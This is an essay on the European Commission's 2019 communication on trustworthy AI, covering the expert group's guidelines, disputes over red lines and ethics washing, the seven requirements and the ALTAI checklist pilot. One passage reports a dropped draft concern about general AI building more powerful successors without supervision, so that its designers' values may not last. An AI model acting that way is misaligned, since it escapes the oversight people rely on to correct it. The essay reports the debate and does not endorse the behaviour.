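# "Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence": the European Commission's 2019 communication and its path to the AI Act

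## How the guidelines came to be written, April 2018 to March 2019

*Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, COM(2019) 168, is a short policy document on how companies and public bodies in the European Union should develop and use AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 8 April 2019. The Commission uses "human-centric" to describe AI that serves people and their well-being and is not an end in itself. In the document, it endorsed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, from human oversight to accountability, and invited organisations to test a checklist based on them. Both the requirements and the checklist came from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an independent group of 52 experts published the same day after nine months of work and much quarrelling.

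The Commission's document is a communication, a text in which the Commission states its policy or announces its plans, and it is not legally binding. A regulation, such as the General Data Protection Regulation or the AI Act of 2024, is law. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a regulation is binding in every member state without national parliaments having to pass it again. In most cases, the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, must both agree to the text.

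A communication needs only the Commission's own agreement, but every commissioner's cabinet and every department has to consent, including those the subject hardly affects, according to Smuha (2019) in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the expert group for the Commission, so she knew the process from the inside and had some reason to defend it. The experts' guidelines ranked lower than a communication. The Commission has around 700 active expert groups, is not bound by their advice, and seldom issues a communication about it.

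### The strategy and the coordinated plan

In October 2017 the European Council, which brings together the member states' heads of state or government, asked the European Commission for a European approach to AI. The Commission responded with *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a strategy dated 25 April 2018 with three aims. The first was to strengthen the EU's technological and industrial capacity and get more firms and public bodies to use AI. The second was to prepare for the social and economic changes AI would bring, through education, training and social protection. The third was to ensure an appropriate ethical and legal framework, for which the Commission promised draft ethics guidelines by the end of the year.

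Much of the strategy is about money. In 2016, private investors put roughly EUR 12.1–18.6 billion into AI in North America and EUR 6.5–9.7 billion in Asia, but only EUR 2.4–3.2 billion in Europe. The Commission presented respect for the EU's values partly as a way to catch up, since people's trust in the technology would give European companies a competitive edge.

On 7 December 2018 the European Commission followed its strategy with the *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), prepared with the member states, Norway and Switzerland. The plan included a target the Commission had already put forward in April, of EUR 20 billion a year in public and private investment in AI over the next decade. About EUR 7 billion a year would come from the member states and the Commission, and the Commission proposed to provide at least EUR 1 billion of that from EU programmes. The plan was a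 non-binding proposal (Stix, 2021). It also contained the timetable for the ethics guidelines, with a first version due by the end of 2018 and a final one in March 2019.

### The expert group

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the Commission had set up in June 2018, had to keep to that timetable. Its tasks were to write ethics guidelines for those who develop, deploy or use AI, and to recommend policies and investments to the EU institutions and the member states. As part of those recommendations, it had to advise on whether new binding rules were necessary. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who also sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, chaired the group. Its members came from 28 countries, and 44 per cent of them were women.

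Counts of the group's industry representatives differ. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, counted 23 people from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. The journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 26 from industry, exactly half the group, in *No red lines*, an article that the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch published in English. Their figure is higher because it includes trade associations. Metzinger's figures already total 52, so he presumably counted the three association representatives under academia or civil society. Klöver and Fanta found only four experts in ethics. The group had no academic expert on data protection. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, told Klöver and Fanta that the group was too industry-dominated. She said SAP in effect had three voices: its own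 AI specialist, the lobby association Digitaleurope and the chairman.

Smuha answers that the numbers mattered less than they seem to. The rules of procedure called for consensus, with a vote only where consensus failed, so no set of stakeholders could force its views on the others. Any member could also refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, and nobody did. That is true, but a consensus rule protects better against unwelcome additions than against deletions, since a faction that cannot impose a sentence can still block one, and the disputes that later became public were mostly about deletions.

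### From the first draft to delivery

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its first draft, the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, on 18 December 2018, about six months after its first meeting. The draft describes two components of trustworthy AI, an "ethical purpose" and technical robustness. An ethical purpose means respecting fundamental rights, existing regulation and certain core values. The group set out five principles (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability), derived ten requirements from them, and used these to write a provisional version of the assessment list in the later communication. It stressed that the text was neither legally binding nor an official Commission document.

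Anyone could comment through the European AI Alliance, an online forum that the Commission had opened alongside the group. The law firm Freshfields, which had taken part in the group's workshops, gave the deadline as 18 January in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, but the consultation ran until 1 February, according to the European Commission's web page *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The Commission later reported 511 comments from contributors including companies, associations, research institutes and individuals. Representatives of the member states gave the group their views in January. On 18 February 2019 the Council adopted conclusions on AI in which it took note of the coming guidelines and backed the Commission's effort to promote an EU approach to ethics internationally.

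Smuha describes how the comments changed the text. Many commenters objected that the draft blurred ethics and law, and at worst seemed to offer ethics as a substitute for law. After a small legal task force reviewed the document, the group expanded the two components to three: AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Other commenters asked what a developer should do when two requirements conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs. It also dropped the aim of trustworthy AI "made in Europe", because such a framework should cover every system used in Europe, wherever its makers are. The group removed beneficence, which its members had argued hard over, from the list of principles, and reduced the ten requirements to seven.

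On some points the comments were as divided as the group, with some readers finding the tone towards AI too negative and others too optimistic. After nine meetings, the members settled the text in March 2019 and delivered it to the Commission the same month. They had hoped to try out the assessment list on a few real cases first but had no time, so they proposed a public test after publication instead.

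### The dispute over red lines

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were initially responsible for defining "red lines", uses of AI that the guidelines would have ruled out altogether. They organised several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as practised in China, the automated identification of individuals by face recognition, and disguised AI systems, where people do not know they are dealing with a machine.

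The term "red lines" does not appear in the final guidelines. According to Metzinger, the many industry representatives pressed for it to be removed from the document entirely. Pachl named one in particular, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, whose members include Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so the claim about her role rests on Pachl alone. Pachl was hardly neutral, because the two women shared responsibility for drafting the group's policy recommendations and disagreed about regulation, with Digitaleurope seeing little need for stricter laws.

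There is better evidence for the disappearance itself. Freshfields reported that an earlier, leaked draft had contained a list of "Red Lines for the application of AI", uses which "should not happen on EU-territory". The corresponding heading in the draft of 18 December is "Critical concerns raised by AI". The wording therefore changed before the public consultation, so the 511 comments cannot have caused it. This supports Metzinger's account of what happened, but not his claim about who was behind it.

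The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence kept all four subjects in its December draft, but with qualifications. It wrote that automatic identification raises strong concerns where existing law or the protection of core values does not clearly warrant it, but is sometimes desirable, for instance in detecting fraud or terrorist financing. It also wrote that large-scale scoring by public authorities endangers citizens' freedom and autonomy, "especially" when the scoring is disproportionate or has no publicly known legitimate purpose. Developers of covert systems, in the group's view, should make sure that people know, or can find out, that they are interacting with a machine. On autonomous weapons, the group supported the European Parliament's call for a common, legally binding position, but added that such weapons can also reduce collateral damage. The group noted above the list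 that its members had not agreed on how far these areas were a concern.

Smuha quotes two passages from the final version that set ethical limits. In one, the group treats certain fundamental rights, including human dignity, as absolute and not open to balancing. In the other, it says that a system should not go ahead in a form for which no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Taken literally, then, Metzinger's comment that "there are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document" goes too far. But these limits are much weaker than the red lines he and Bergmann had proposed, which would have named forbidden uses in advance. Under the passage on trade-offs, the organisation that wants to build or use the system judges for itself whether it has reached the limit.

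Another member of the group gave a milder account in DataEthics' *A human centric approach to AI*. The member said that red lines or critical concerns had been under discussion from the outset, that the guidelines now described them "in very general terms", and that the group would come back to them. The group did so in its June 2019 policy recommendations, calling on the Commission to explore binding rules on the critical concerns. The digital rights organisation Access Now, in *Algorithmic accountability*, urged the Commission to lay down Europe's red lines, and the AI Act now contains a list of bans.

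### The passage on long-term risks

The December draft also listed "potential longer-term" concerns among its critical concerns. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence argued that some developments may be very improbable from today's point of view, but could do so much harm that it is worth spending resources to reduce the uncertainty. The group gave three examples. The first was artificial consciousness, meaning systems with subjective experience, which might bring about large amounts of suffering. The second was artificial moral agents, systems that reach moral judgements of their own and act on them, which would make it hard to keep responsibility with humans. The third was artificial general intelligence able to build more powerful successors without supervision, with no guarantee that the designers' values would last from one generation to the next. According to a note,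 the passage was "highly controversial" among the members.

Only a footnote remains in the final guidelines, according to which some members think such things could be long-term risks, while "many others consider this unrealistic".

Industry members do not seem to have been the chief opponents here. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. They name no source and print no reply from either, so the report is unconfirmed. It may come from Metzinger, who had helped to write the passage. Smuha mentions no threats but confirms the quarrel. She writes that no other point caused so much discussion, and that the members were still debating it in the last hour of the last meeting. She adds that on the most controversial questions, including this one, the divisions often did not follow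 stakeholder groups. Most members accepted that long-term risks deserve assessment, but they could not agree on whether general intelligence and artificial moral agents belong among them. Metzinger conceded that these scenarios were very unlikely, but held that this was no reason to ignore them.

The mathematician Olle Häggström had also helped Metzinger with some text towards the end of the work. Häggström (2019) writes in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that none of it got into the guidelines. He shared Metzinger's disappointment with the result.

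### The charge of "ethics washing"

Metzinger called what he thought he had witnessed "ethics washing", which he defined as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. Ben Wagner had already used the term in 2018, in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. In an April 2019 op-ed for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, which Häggström quotes, Metzinger accused industry of cultivating such debates "to buy time". The extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* are harsher. In them, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", since only humans can be trustworthy, and said the talk of it was really about developing future markets, with ethics as public decoration for an investment strategy.

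The group's reply to the conceptual objection, as Smuha explains it, was that "trustworthiness" referred to the people and organisations around a system as well as to the system itself. Metzinger's point about markets had some basis, because the Commission had openly presented trust as a competitive advantage.

The accusation of delay is harder to assess. Klöver and Fanta report that the group broke off its discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear that the guidelines would not be ready in time, and they saw Digitaleurope and its members as the beneficiaries. However, the policy recommendations came out on 26 June 2019, roughly when the Commission had wanted them. In them, the group asked for consideration of mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives, which a lobby against regulation would be unlikely to want.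 Smuha also points out that the Commission had given the group the task of writing something non-binding, that many existing EU laws already applied to AI, and that nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. These points are a fair defence of the group, but they do not fully answer Metzinger's charge, which concerned what companies hoped to gain from the exercise. There is little evidence about that beyond the participants' own accounts.

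Metzinger still saw value in the guidelines. He signed them along with everyone else, and in the same op-ed he called them "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world, with nothing comparable in the United States or China. He considered their legal anchoring in European fundamental values excellent and the choice of abstract principles at least acceptable, but he thought their substance had suffered on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. Times Higher Education reported that he told a conference the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated" but also the "best thing we have on the planet right now". He wanted universities and civil society to take the discussion out of industry's hands, and he told Klöver and Fanta that he wanted rules that were "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised".

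## What the communication of 8 April 2019 says

In the communication, the European Commission "welcomes" the expert group's work and considers it valuable input for its policy-making. It uses a stronger word, "supports", for the seven requirements, and encourages companies and public bodies to apply them. It also asks these organisations to test the assessment list and report whether it needs changing. The Commission endorsed the seven requirements as summarised in the communication, but did not adopt everything the experts had written about them.

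The Commission adds that the guidelines create no new legal obligations. But EU rules on safety, privacy, personal data and the environment already cover parts of the seven requirements, so a company that ignored the requirements could still break the law. In a footnote, the Commission cites the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

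The Commission justified adding ethics guidelines to the law on the grounds that AI enables machines to learn, and to make and carry out decisions without human intervention. Such decisions may be based on incomplete data, tampered with by an attacker, biased, or wrong. The Commission feared that they could cause harm and make citizens reluctant to use the technology. It also wanted developers in every member state to face the same ethical expectations. It neither announced a law on AI nor ruled one out, but said it would evaluate the outcome after the pilot and "propose any next steps".

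### What the Commission left out

Ó Fathaigh (2019) summarises the three chapters of the 41-page guidelines in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In the first, the experts start from fundamental rights and set out four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The second contains the seven requirements and the third the assessment list. The Commission's communication keeps the three components of trustworthy AI (lawful, ethical, robust) and the seven requirements, but does not reproduce the assessment list. Instead of listing the four principles, it refers to the values on which the EU is founded, such as human dignity, freedom, democracy and equality.

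The omission matters most where two requirements conflict. The Commission reduces this subject to one sentence, calling trade-offs often unavoidable and asking organisations to deal with them rationally and methodically and to account for them. It omits both of the experts' ethical limits, on unacceptable trade-offs and on absolute rights. Of the four subjects in the dispute over red lines, the communication mentions only disguised AI systems. In a footnote, the Commission promises ethical guidance for judging AI projects under the European Defence Fund, but it does not mention autonomous weapons.

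### The seven requirements

Under human agency and oversight, the Commission asks that AI systems help people make better-informed choices in line with their own goals, without limiting or misleading them. People must also be able to control the system, and a footnote describes three ways to arrange this. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which the Commission thinks is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". With a human on the loop, a person can intervene during the design cycle and monitors the system in operation. With a human in command, a person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides when and how to use it. This can include deciding not to use it in a given situation, setting how much discretion people keep while using it, or ensuring that someone can override its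 decisions.

A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications could have all three kinds of human oversight. An employee who confirms or rejects each recommendation is in the loop. One who helped set the criteria and now watches the pattern of refusals is on the loop. A manager who can withdraw the system from mortgage lending is in command.

The Commission adds that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. If the bank stopped checking each application, it would have to test the system more thoroughly beforehand. The Commission does not say how much more testing a given loss of oversight requires.

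For technical robustness and safety, the Commission asks developers to build systems that cope with errors throughout their life cycle and withstand both open attacks and subtler attempts to manipulate the data or the algorithm. Developers also need a fall-back plan for when something goes wrong. Results should be reproducible, and decisions should be accurate or at least come with a correct indication of how accurate they are. Developers should also keep unintended consequences small and, where possible, reversible.

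On privacy and data governance, the Commission warns that AI may infer a person's sexual orientation, religion or political views from digital records of their behaviour. People should therefore have full control over their own data, and nobody should use it to harm or discriminate against them. Developers should deal with biases and mistakes in a data set before they train a system on it, and should test and document their data and processes at every step from planning to deployment. The same applies to systems that an organisation buys from others.

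For transparency, an organisation should log its system's decisions and document how the system reached them, including how people gathered and labelled the data and which algorithm they used. It should explain decisions in a way suited to the person asking, "to the extent possible". It should also be open about why it uses the system and how far the system shapes the organisation's decisions, which the Commission calls business model transparency. Users should know that they are dealing with AI, what it can and cannot do, and who is responsible for it. The words "to the extent possible" weaken the duty to explain when the developers themselves cannot say how a system reached its result, which is when people would most want an explanation. The Commission's remedy is more research. In the extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Metzinger complained that the guidelines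 used rhetoric to cover up difficult problems such as explainability.

The fifth requirement, diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, concerns bias that comes from old or incomplete data or from how programmers write code. It also covers companies that deliberately exploit consumers' biases. The Commission recommends diverse design teams, consultation with the people a system may affect, and designs that people with disabilities can use. The sixth requirement, societal and environmental well-being, is the vaguest of the seven, and it is hard to see how an auditor would establish that a developer had failed to meet it. Developers should consider the environment, "other sentient beings" and future generations, and should take particular care with systems that affect elections or the forming of political opinions.

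The last requirement, accountability, is about checking the other six. Internal and external auditors should be able to assess a system, and their reports should be available. External audits matter especially for applications that affect fundamental rights, in which the Commission includes safety-critical ones. Organisations should identify, document and reduce possible harms, and people who are unjustly harmed should have an accessible way to get redress. The Commission does not name a body to carry out the audits or hear complaints.

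All seven requirements apply to every AI system, but not with the same force. The Commission calls this an impact-based approach. An application that suggests an unsuitable book does much less damage than one that misdiagnoses a cancer, so its supervision could be less strict. The bookseller should still consider privacy and bias, but its application does not need the thorough testing and outside audits expected of the cancer software. A system that ranks job applicants or sets insurance premiums lies somewhere between these extremes, and in 2019 the Commission left it to each organisation to decide where. A legal category of high-risk uses came only with the white paper and the AI Act.

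### Trust as a selling point

The Commission calls ethical AI "a win-win proposition". It argues that respect for fundamental rights is essential in itself and also makes the public readier to accept AI. It adds that European companies could extend their reputation for safe, high-quality products to a "brand" of trustworthy AI and gain an advantage over their competitors. Andrus Ansip, then the commissioner in charge of the digital single market, made the same case in the press statement carried by European Interest's *Artificial intelligence*. He and the Commission both describe the ethical dimension of AI as "not a luxury feature or an add-on".

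The Commission cites no evidence that customers would prefer European systems for this reason, and the argument has two weaknesses. First, a brand helps a seller only if buyers can tell it from imitations, but the Commission created no label or certificate, and organisations were to check themselves against the assessment list. The Commission writes that the pilot would help to ensure that AI products live up to the promise, but the pilot's stated task was to find out whether the list worked, and a list that works does not guarantee that the products of organisations using it will too. Second, American or Chinese companies could also follow the seven requirements and would then have the same claim to be trustworthy.

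### Partners abroad

The Commission also wanted other countries to adopt its approach. Debate on AI ethics had intensified after Japan made the topic a priority of its G7 presidency in 2016. The Commission believed the EU could lead the development of international guidelines and, if possible, a way of assessing systems against them. It promised to explore how far the EU's guidelines could converge with drafts from countries such as Japan, Canada and Singapore, and how companies from outside the EU could join the pilot. It would also contribute to the G7, the G20 and the work of international standards bodies.

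Two international agreements followed within about two months. On 22 May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its Principles on AI, as Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records. On 8 and 9 June, G20 trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, and issued a statement committing the group to "a human-centered approach to AI" (G20, 2019). They attached the G20 AI Principles, which, like the EU guidelines, are non-binding. The five principles are: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. These resemble the EU's seven requirements, but neither human oversight nor privacy has its own heading. Japan's Ministry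 of Internal Affairs and Communications reports in *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy* that this was the first time the G20 had agreed on human-centred principles for AI.

The EU and its partners were plainly moving in the same direction, but it is much less clear that the Commission was leading them. The news service Agence Europe, in *G20 countries support digital framework focused on people*, described the G20 as following the example of the EU and the OECD. The ministers wrote that they had drawn their principles from the OECD's text. The OECD had adopted that text only six weeks after the communication, which leaves little time for the communication to have shaped it, though European governments may have influenced it in other ways. The phrase "human-centred" is also weak evidence of EU influence, because the Japanese hosts had been promoting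 their own "human-centered future society", called Society 5.0.

The most tangible result was a project that the Commission announced in a footnote as a planned "international alliance for a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence". It was to promote ethical guidelines among like-minded countries, work towards common principles and monitor the uptake of AI around the world. The project went ahead as InTouchAI.eu, under the more modest title of an "international outreach" initiative. The Commission's foreign policy instruments service paid for it, according to Aguerre and Hasselbalch's *The EU Human Centric Approach to AI*, a paper based on a report for the project. In the European Commission's *European Human-Centric Approaches to AI & Collaborations Shown at PPF & COP27*, a member of the project describes its work as supporting officials in policy dialogues with the United States,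 India, Japan and others. The consultancy PwC, one of the contractors, writes in *Support for International outreach for human-centric artificial intelligence initiative* that it helped to organise an assembly of the European AI Alliance in Madrid in November 2023. This diplomacy may be useful, but it is far from a shared method of assessing AI systems.

The choice of partners has lasted better. The EU again sought closer ties with Japan, Canada and Singapore in the strategy for digital alliances it published in June 2025 (Armangau, 2025, *EU launches global digital strategy to build tech alliances*).

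Within the EU, the Commission also promised up to four networks of AI research centres, networks of digital innovation hubs, and talks on sharing data in transport, healthcare and manufacturing, all by the third quarter of 2019. It was preparing guidance on the Product Liability Directive and a report on the challenges AI poses for safety and liability rules.

### "Ethics are not enforceable protections"

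Three organisations with members in the expert group responded the same day: BEUC, Access Now, and ANEC, which represents consumers in technical standard-setting. In BEUC's *AI ethic guidance a first step* (2019), they supported the guidelines but stressed that these "can only be a first step". Ursula Pachl of BEUC said that ethics are not enforceable protections and called for mandatory rules to make AI decisions fair, accountable and transparent. Fanny Hidvégi of Access Now said that the guidelines would help only if they came with adequate safeguards that were enforced.

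The three organisations proposed that the Commission next map the existing laws that apply to AI and find the gaps, update those laws where necessary, review how authorities enforce them, and create new consumer rights to transparency, fairness and accountability. The Commission's planned work on safety and liability partly addressed the call to update laws, but the two sides were further apart on the other three proposals. In the communication, the Commission described the EU's existing legal framework as strong and expected it to set the global standard for human-centric AI, whereas the organisations first wanted to know where that framework failed. They knew the guidelines when they raised their reservations, since their own representatives had helped to write them.

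### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Metzinger's charge of "conceptual nonsense" rested on the premise that only humans can be trustworthy, and many philosophers of trust would agree with that premise. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) traces it to a distinction between trust and mere reliance. I am disappointed if a shelf I rely on collapses, but I am betrayed if a friend gives away my secret, because I had counted on her goodwill or sense of obligation towards me.

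Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this distinction to the guidelines in detail. On Ryan's analysis, to trust someone is to have confidence in them, believe them competent, be vulnerable to their actions, be open to betrayal by them, and expect them to act from goodwill or a normative commitment. AI can meet the first three conditions but not the last two, since it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. People can still predict that the system will work, which Ryan calls reliance. He fears that calling machines trustworthy will shift responsibility away from the people who develop and use them.

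The strength of Ryan's objection depends on what the experts meant by "trustworthy AI". None of their three components requires a machine to have goodwill, and Smuha replied to Metzinger that the term also covered the people and organisations around a system. The communication, too, asks that users know which persons are responsible, which is the opposite of what Ryan fears. But Ryan is right that the experts did not mean only the people. They acknowledged that trustworthiness is not usually a property of machines, and he reads them as still wanting to ascribe it to AI. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) adds that their only clear account of trust is a brief reference to a single earlier work.

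Other philosophers reject the premise. Freiman cites Braun, Bleher and Hummel, who point out that people trust guide dogs, prostheses and institutions, none of which is human. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, defends what he calls a "non-trivial assumption" of the guidelines, that AI systems can themselves be trusted. In his view, a system deserves trust if it meets a set of written commitments for its intended use, covering matters such as accuracy, fairness and explainability. He imagines a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After a series of updates it is as accurate as before, but its explanations have become useless to the doctors, and some of them no longer trust it. Ferrario can explain what went wrong without supposing that the machine betrayed anyone, because the updates changed what the system was supposed to do and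 how well it does it.

This standard is workable, but it does not fully answer Metzinger. Ferrario takes his idea of commitment from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, for whom trusting someone means believing that they have a commitment and relying on them to meet it. In the hospital example, only the system's provider has made a commitment, so if the system falls short, the provider has let the doctors down. Metzinger therefore seems to be right about the word but wrong to dismiss the idea behind it, since "lawful, ethical and robust" would mean the same if the AI were called "reliable", the term Ryan prefers.

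Metzinger's other argument is harder to answer. He wrote that good, robust AI would only help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively. The experts' definition would exclude such a system, because it requires more than robustness. In 2019, however, organisations judged their own answers to the assessment list, so an untrustworthy company was unlikely to fail its own system.

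## Testing the assessment list, June 2019 to July 2020

On 26 June 2019, the day the expert group published its policy recommendations, organisations could begin testing the assessment list from its guidelines. The pilot ran until 1 December and had three channels, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Registered organisations filled in an online survey, and selected organisations gave in-depth interviews. Participants could also share examples of good practice through the European AI Alliance, the forum that had hosted the consultation on the first draft of the guidelines. According to the law firm Wiggin, the interviewees came from the public and private sectors because the group wanted to know what using the list would involve in different fields.

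More than 300 organisations had expressed interest by the day of the launch, according to AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019). Over 450 stakeholders had registered a few days before the pilot closed, according to *Is your AI trustworthy?*, a notice by the law firm Reed Smith. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020) gives the number of participants as only "over 350". The two later figures are compatible because registering did not oblige anyone to answer the survey. Around a hundred registrants seem never to have answered it, or more if the 350 include people who only gave an interview or posted on the forum.

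Neither the Commission nor the expert group appears to have published a full report of the pilot's results. There is only a short summary on the website of the revised list, so outsiders cannot tell which sectors answered, how many small firms took part, or how many participants objected to any particular question. For the December 2018 draft, by contrast, the Commission published the comments of everyone who agreed to publication, along with a summary of how the group had dealt with them, according to Smuha.

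Testing a checklist with volunteers is a good way to find its faults. If a dozen teams misread the same question, the question needs rewriting, whether or not the teams are typical. But such a test is poor evidence of how common a difficulty is, because organisations that sign up to test an ethics checklist probably care more about the subject than most and have more staff to spare. Those that registered and dropped out may also have found the list hardest to use.

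The pilot also could not show whether the list makes AI systems more trustworthy, because the survey, the interviews and the forum collected opinions about the list. Showing that would have required an independent examination of AI systems, comparing those whose developers had used the list with those whose developers had not. A more modest test would have been to have two teams apply the list to the same system and see whether they reached the same result, but opinions could not answer that question either.

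### From the 2019 list to ALTAI

The expert group presented its revised list, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), on 17 July 2020, some months later than planned. According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, participants had found shortcomings in the first list's feasibility, content, structure, and relation to existing rules and best practices.

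The group shortened the list and added jumps so that users can skip questions that an earlier answer makes irrelevant. It made the wording and order of the questions more consistent, cut duplicates, and removed many adjectives that users could interpret as they liked. It also separated legal obligations from recommendations. That was probably the most important change, since a company that mistakes a duty under data protection law for optional advice may break that law.

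ALTAI has 63 questions, according to *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*. A team at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork, Ireland, turned it into a web tool. For each of the seven requirements, users answer questions about their system and then rate their own organisation from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate"). The tool plots the seven ratings on a radar diagram and generates recommendations from some of the answers. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, complain that users cannot see how much each answer contributes to the scores. The expert group advises organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using the list. Radclyffe and colleagues would have expected a missing or failed rights assessment to lower the result considerably, but it does not.

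### One question before and after

Suppose a company uses AI to rank job applicants, and a recruiter reads the top twenty applications and invites some of the applicants to an interview. The first question on human oversight in the 2019 list was whether the company had considered the appropriate level of human control for this particular system and use. The questions that followed were who the human in control was, and at which moments or with which tools that person could intervene. The company could have replied that a recruiter makes the final decision. A more careful team, trying to list the moments of intervention, would have noticed that nobody opens the applications ranked below twentieth.

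In 2020 the experts replaced the open question with a list of options, which Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) reproduces. The company now states whether its system is self-learning or autonomous, or whether a human oversees it in the loop, on the loop or in command. The company also states whether the overseers have had training, whether it can detect and respond to harmful effects on users or on the people the system assesses, and whether there is a "stop" button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation.

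The new version is easier to answer. The word "appropriate" is gone, and the question about training is useful, because an untrained recruiter may simply trust the ranking. But the company no longer has to describe who intervenes and when. It would probably tick "human in the loop", which is true only of the twenty applicants whose papers the recruiter reads. The stop button would not help the other applicants, since it halts the ranking without showing whom the system has wrongly rejected.

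Rewording the checklist cannot fully solve this, because a checklist records which measures a company has, not whether they work. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a continuum from simple checklists to empirical tests of whether oversight is effective in a specific setting. The company could, for example, place a few strong applications near the bottom of the ranking and see whether the recruiter finds them. This would take more work than completing a checklist, but it would reveal the problem immediately.

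### The guidelines stayed as they were

The Commission had promised in the communication to update the guidelines, but the expert group revised only the assessment list. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) still offers the text of 8 April 2019, with ALTAI in place of the old list. ALTAI has its own glossary and examples but refers users to the 2019 text for further guidance on its questions. The passages on trade-offs, explainability and long-term risks have therefore not changed since the group last quarrelled over them. The group has since disbanded, so a revision now looks unlikely.

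### The Committee's call for law and a certificate

On 30 October 2019, while the pilot was still running, the European Economic and Social Committee adopted *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), its formal opinion on the Commission's communication, by 198 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. The Committee represents employers, workers and other civil-society groups and advises the EU institutions. It welcomed the human-centric approach but regretted that the Commission had not yet proposed specific measures on consumer rights, the security of AI systems or liability.

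The Committee wanted the Commission to work out which problems codes of ethics and voluntary commitments could deal with, and which needed legislation with oversight and penalties. It left that sorting to the Commission but made some requests of its own. Its priority was rules that make a natural person or legal entity responsible when an AI system does not comply. It also wanted employers to inform and consult workers before introducing systems that affect recruitment or evaluation, and it insisted that people must stay free to decide differently from the system. The Commission discussed gaps in the law in its white paper of February 2020.

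The Committee's most original proposal was a "European trusted-AI Business Certificate", based partly on the assessment list, for companies that comply with all the rules. It reasoned that nobody can explain the decisions of machine-learning systems in simple terms and that regular updates change the systems, so it is better to rely on trustworthy companies and professionals than on algorithms. This is close to Metzinger's view that only humans can be trustworthy, but the Committee drew a more practical conclusion.

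A certificate would have given the Commission's "brand" of trustworthy AI the label it lacked, but it would have meant little if companies had earned it by answering the assessment list themselves. The Committee seems to have recognised this, since it also called for a robust certification system based on test procedures.

Only the organisation that completes ALTAI can see its results. According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI*, the experts do not guarantee that a system assessed with the tool meets the seven requirements. When ALTAI appeared, Inside Global Tech noted that companies had no formal scheme for showing that they followed it.

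### ALTAI in use

The tool seems to work best for people who know their system in detail. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied it to SMIRK, a research prototype they were helping to develop, which brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. The questions on oversight led them to concrete design decisions. Because nobody can abort the system's decision in the moment, they concluded that its developers need proper training in overseeing it. They also saw that the system could learn from unnecessary braking only if drivers had a way to report it, such as a feedback button. They still found redundant questions, although the expert group had tried to remove them, and asked for versions adapted to particular industries and stages of a system's life.

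Other users have had mixed experiences. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) describes using the tool on three health projects for older people. The project partners called it reliable and easy to use, but one person answered for each project, so there was no second assessment to compare with the first. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* describes the assessment of an industrial system that scored lower on human oversight and societal well-being than on the other five requirements. The tool made no recommendations on either, although advice would have been most useful there.

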